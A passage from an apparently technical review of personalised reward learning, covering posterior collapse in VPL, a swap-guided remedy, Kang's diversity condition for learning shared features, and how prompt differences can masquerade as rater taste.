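D is a rater's set of comparisons, q(z|D) is the inferred distribution of z, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution shared by all raters. The KL term penalises information about the rater in z. If q(z|D) equals p(z) for every rater, the penalty is zero and z carries no information about the rater, which researchers call posterior collapse.

Kim and Kim tested VPL on simulated raters who were designed to have different preferences. Each type of rater chose answers using GPT-4's scores for a different quality. One dataset had two types, for helpfulness and honesty, and the other had four, with instruction-following and truthfulness added. The table shows results with the larger of two language models. A dimension of z counts as active if its inferred mean varies noticeably between raters.

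| | Active dimensions of z | Accuracy with z | Accuracy of a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types, VPL | 0% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Four types, Swap-guided Preference Learning | 96% | 62.2% | 57.4% |
| Two types, VPL | 91% | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| Two types, Swap-guided Preference Learning | 97% | 63.7% | 62.6% |

With four types of rater, VPL made no use of z at any value of β or with either language model the researchers tried. Someone who ran only VPL might conclude that the raters agreed, even though they had four different standards and another method could use the differences.

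Kim and Kim suggest that noisy comparisons of long texts are hard to compress into z, and that the reward network can fit the choices fairly well from the prompt and answers alone. The penalty probably isn't the main cause. The largest β they tested was 0.00003, so even 10 nats of information about each rater, enough to distinguish thousands of types, would add a penalty of only 0.0003 nats. It seems more likely that training missed a better solution that used z than that the best solution ignored z.

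Their remedy pairs each rater with an artificial one who makes the opposite choice every time, and trains the network to give the artificial rater a mirror-image z. It also lets z follow a more flexible distribution and adjusts how strongly z affects the reward. Like PEMIRL's mutual-information term, these changes make it harder to learn a reward that doesn't depend on z.

A model can also use z without predicting much better. With two types of rater, VPL used 91% of z's dimensions but predicted only 0.1 points better than a shared reward. The training objective, as written, scores z on the same comparisons used to infer it, so a modeller with real raters should test z on other comparisons.

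Posterior collapse is less likely to explain why RBD showed no gain, because RBD has no network for inferring deviations. Removing its penalty altogether still produced no benefit.

### When diversity between users helps learning

Differences between people can help a model learn the features they share, much as Cao and colleagues used differences between agents to identify a common reward. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies when this makes personalised learning fast. User i's reward is

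R_i(s,a) = λ_iᵀ φ(s,a)

where φ(s,a) is a list of J features that the model has to learn, and λ_i contains the user's weights on them. The diversity condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in which an error in the features could change someone's best answer. It holds whenever the matrix G = E[λ_i λ_iᵀ] has full rank, which means that any change to the features alters at least one user's reward.

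Suppose the features are warmth and brevity, and two users have weights (1, 1) and (2, 2). If the model overstates an answer's warmth by one unit and understates its brevity by one unit, the errors cancel in both users' rewards, so their choices cannot reveal them. The choices of a third user with weights (1, −1) would reveal them.

Kang proves that if the diversity condition holds, the total loss from recommending wrong answers stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues. If the condition fails, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learning method in a broad class.

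The necessity result may not apply to any case. Kang assumes that the possible models form a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) and that every user's best answer leads the others by at least a fixed margin. The diversity condition fails only if there are wrong models whose rewards come arbitrarily close to the true ones for every user but which still recommend worse answers. Once the rewards differ by less than half the margin, the recommendations must be the same, so the condition seems to hold automatically. The paper's result for previously collected data has no separate diversity assumption, which fits this reading.

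The condition also doesn't test whether raters differ. If there is one feature and everyone gives it a weight of 1, G has full rank even though the users are identical. The users with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) differ, but their G does not have full rank.

Full rank probably matters most for new users, whom the theorems do not cover. If nobody in the data cares about humour, the model cannot learn from their choices what makes an answer funny, so it will work badly for the first user who does care.

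### Separating taste from prompts

Raters can also appear to differ because they saw different prompts. In Anthropic's dataset, most prompts in the helpfulness half are ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness half are attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on the original labels, the models could infer from the prompt which standard applied. Because the prompt is recorded, a shared reward r(s,a) could account for the difference, as it did for the two drivers once the record included rain.

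To hide the standard, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons using the opposite standard. The DPL results above come from this altered dataset, so they show that DPL can detect a hidden conflict, but not that the original data contained one.

The same problem arises with individual raters. Suppose a rater mostly judges medical answers and the shared reward undervalues caution in medicine. Fitting a deviation from the shared reward for that rater can correct the error, and the correction can look like a personal taste for caution. It would even improve predictions on new comparisons, as long as the rater kept getting medical prompts.

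In their artificial data, Eldagla and colleagues had all raters judge answers from the same pool, with 20 answers to each of 60 prompts. If each rater had instead judged answers written to suit that rater, a single reward could have predicted the choices from cues about whom each answer was written for. They also kept every answer to the test prompts out of training, so that a model could not memorise which answers usually won.

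A researcher can have several people judge the same pairs of answers. To test for a particular taste, such as a liking for long answers, the researcher could score each choice 1 if the rater picked the longer answer and 0 otherwise. The label-shuffling test for ships then applies, with raters in place of vessels and pairs of answers in place of routes.

Differences between prompts cannot produce a small p-value in this test, but a rater's mood during one session could. To rule out mood, the researcher would need comparisons from separate days to check whether the raters who favoured long answers on the first day did so again on the second.
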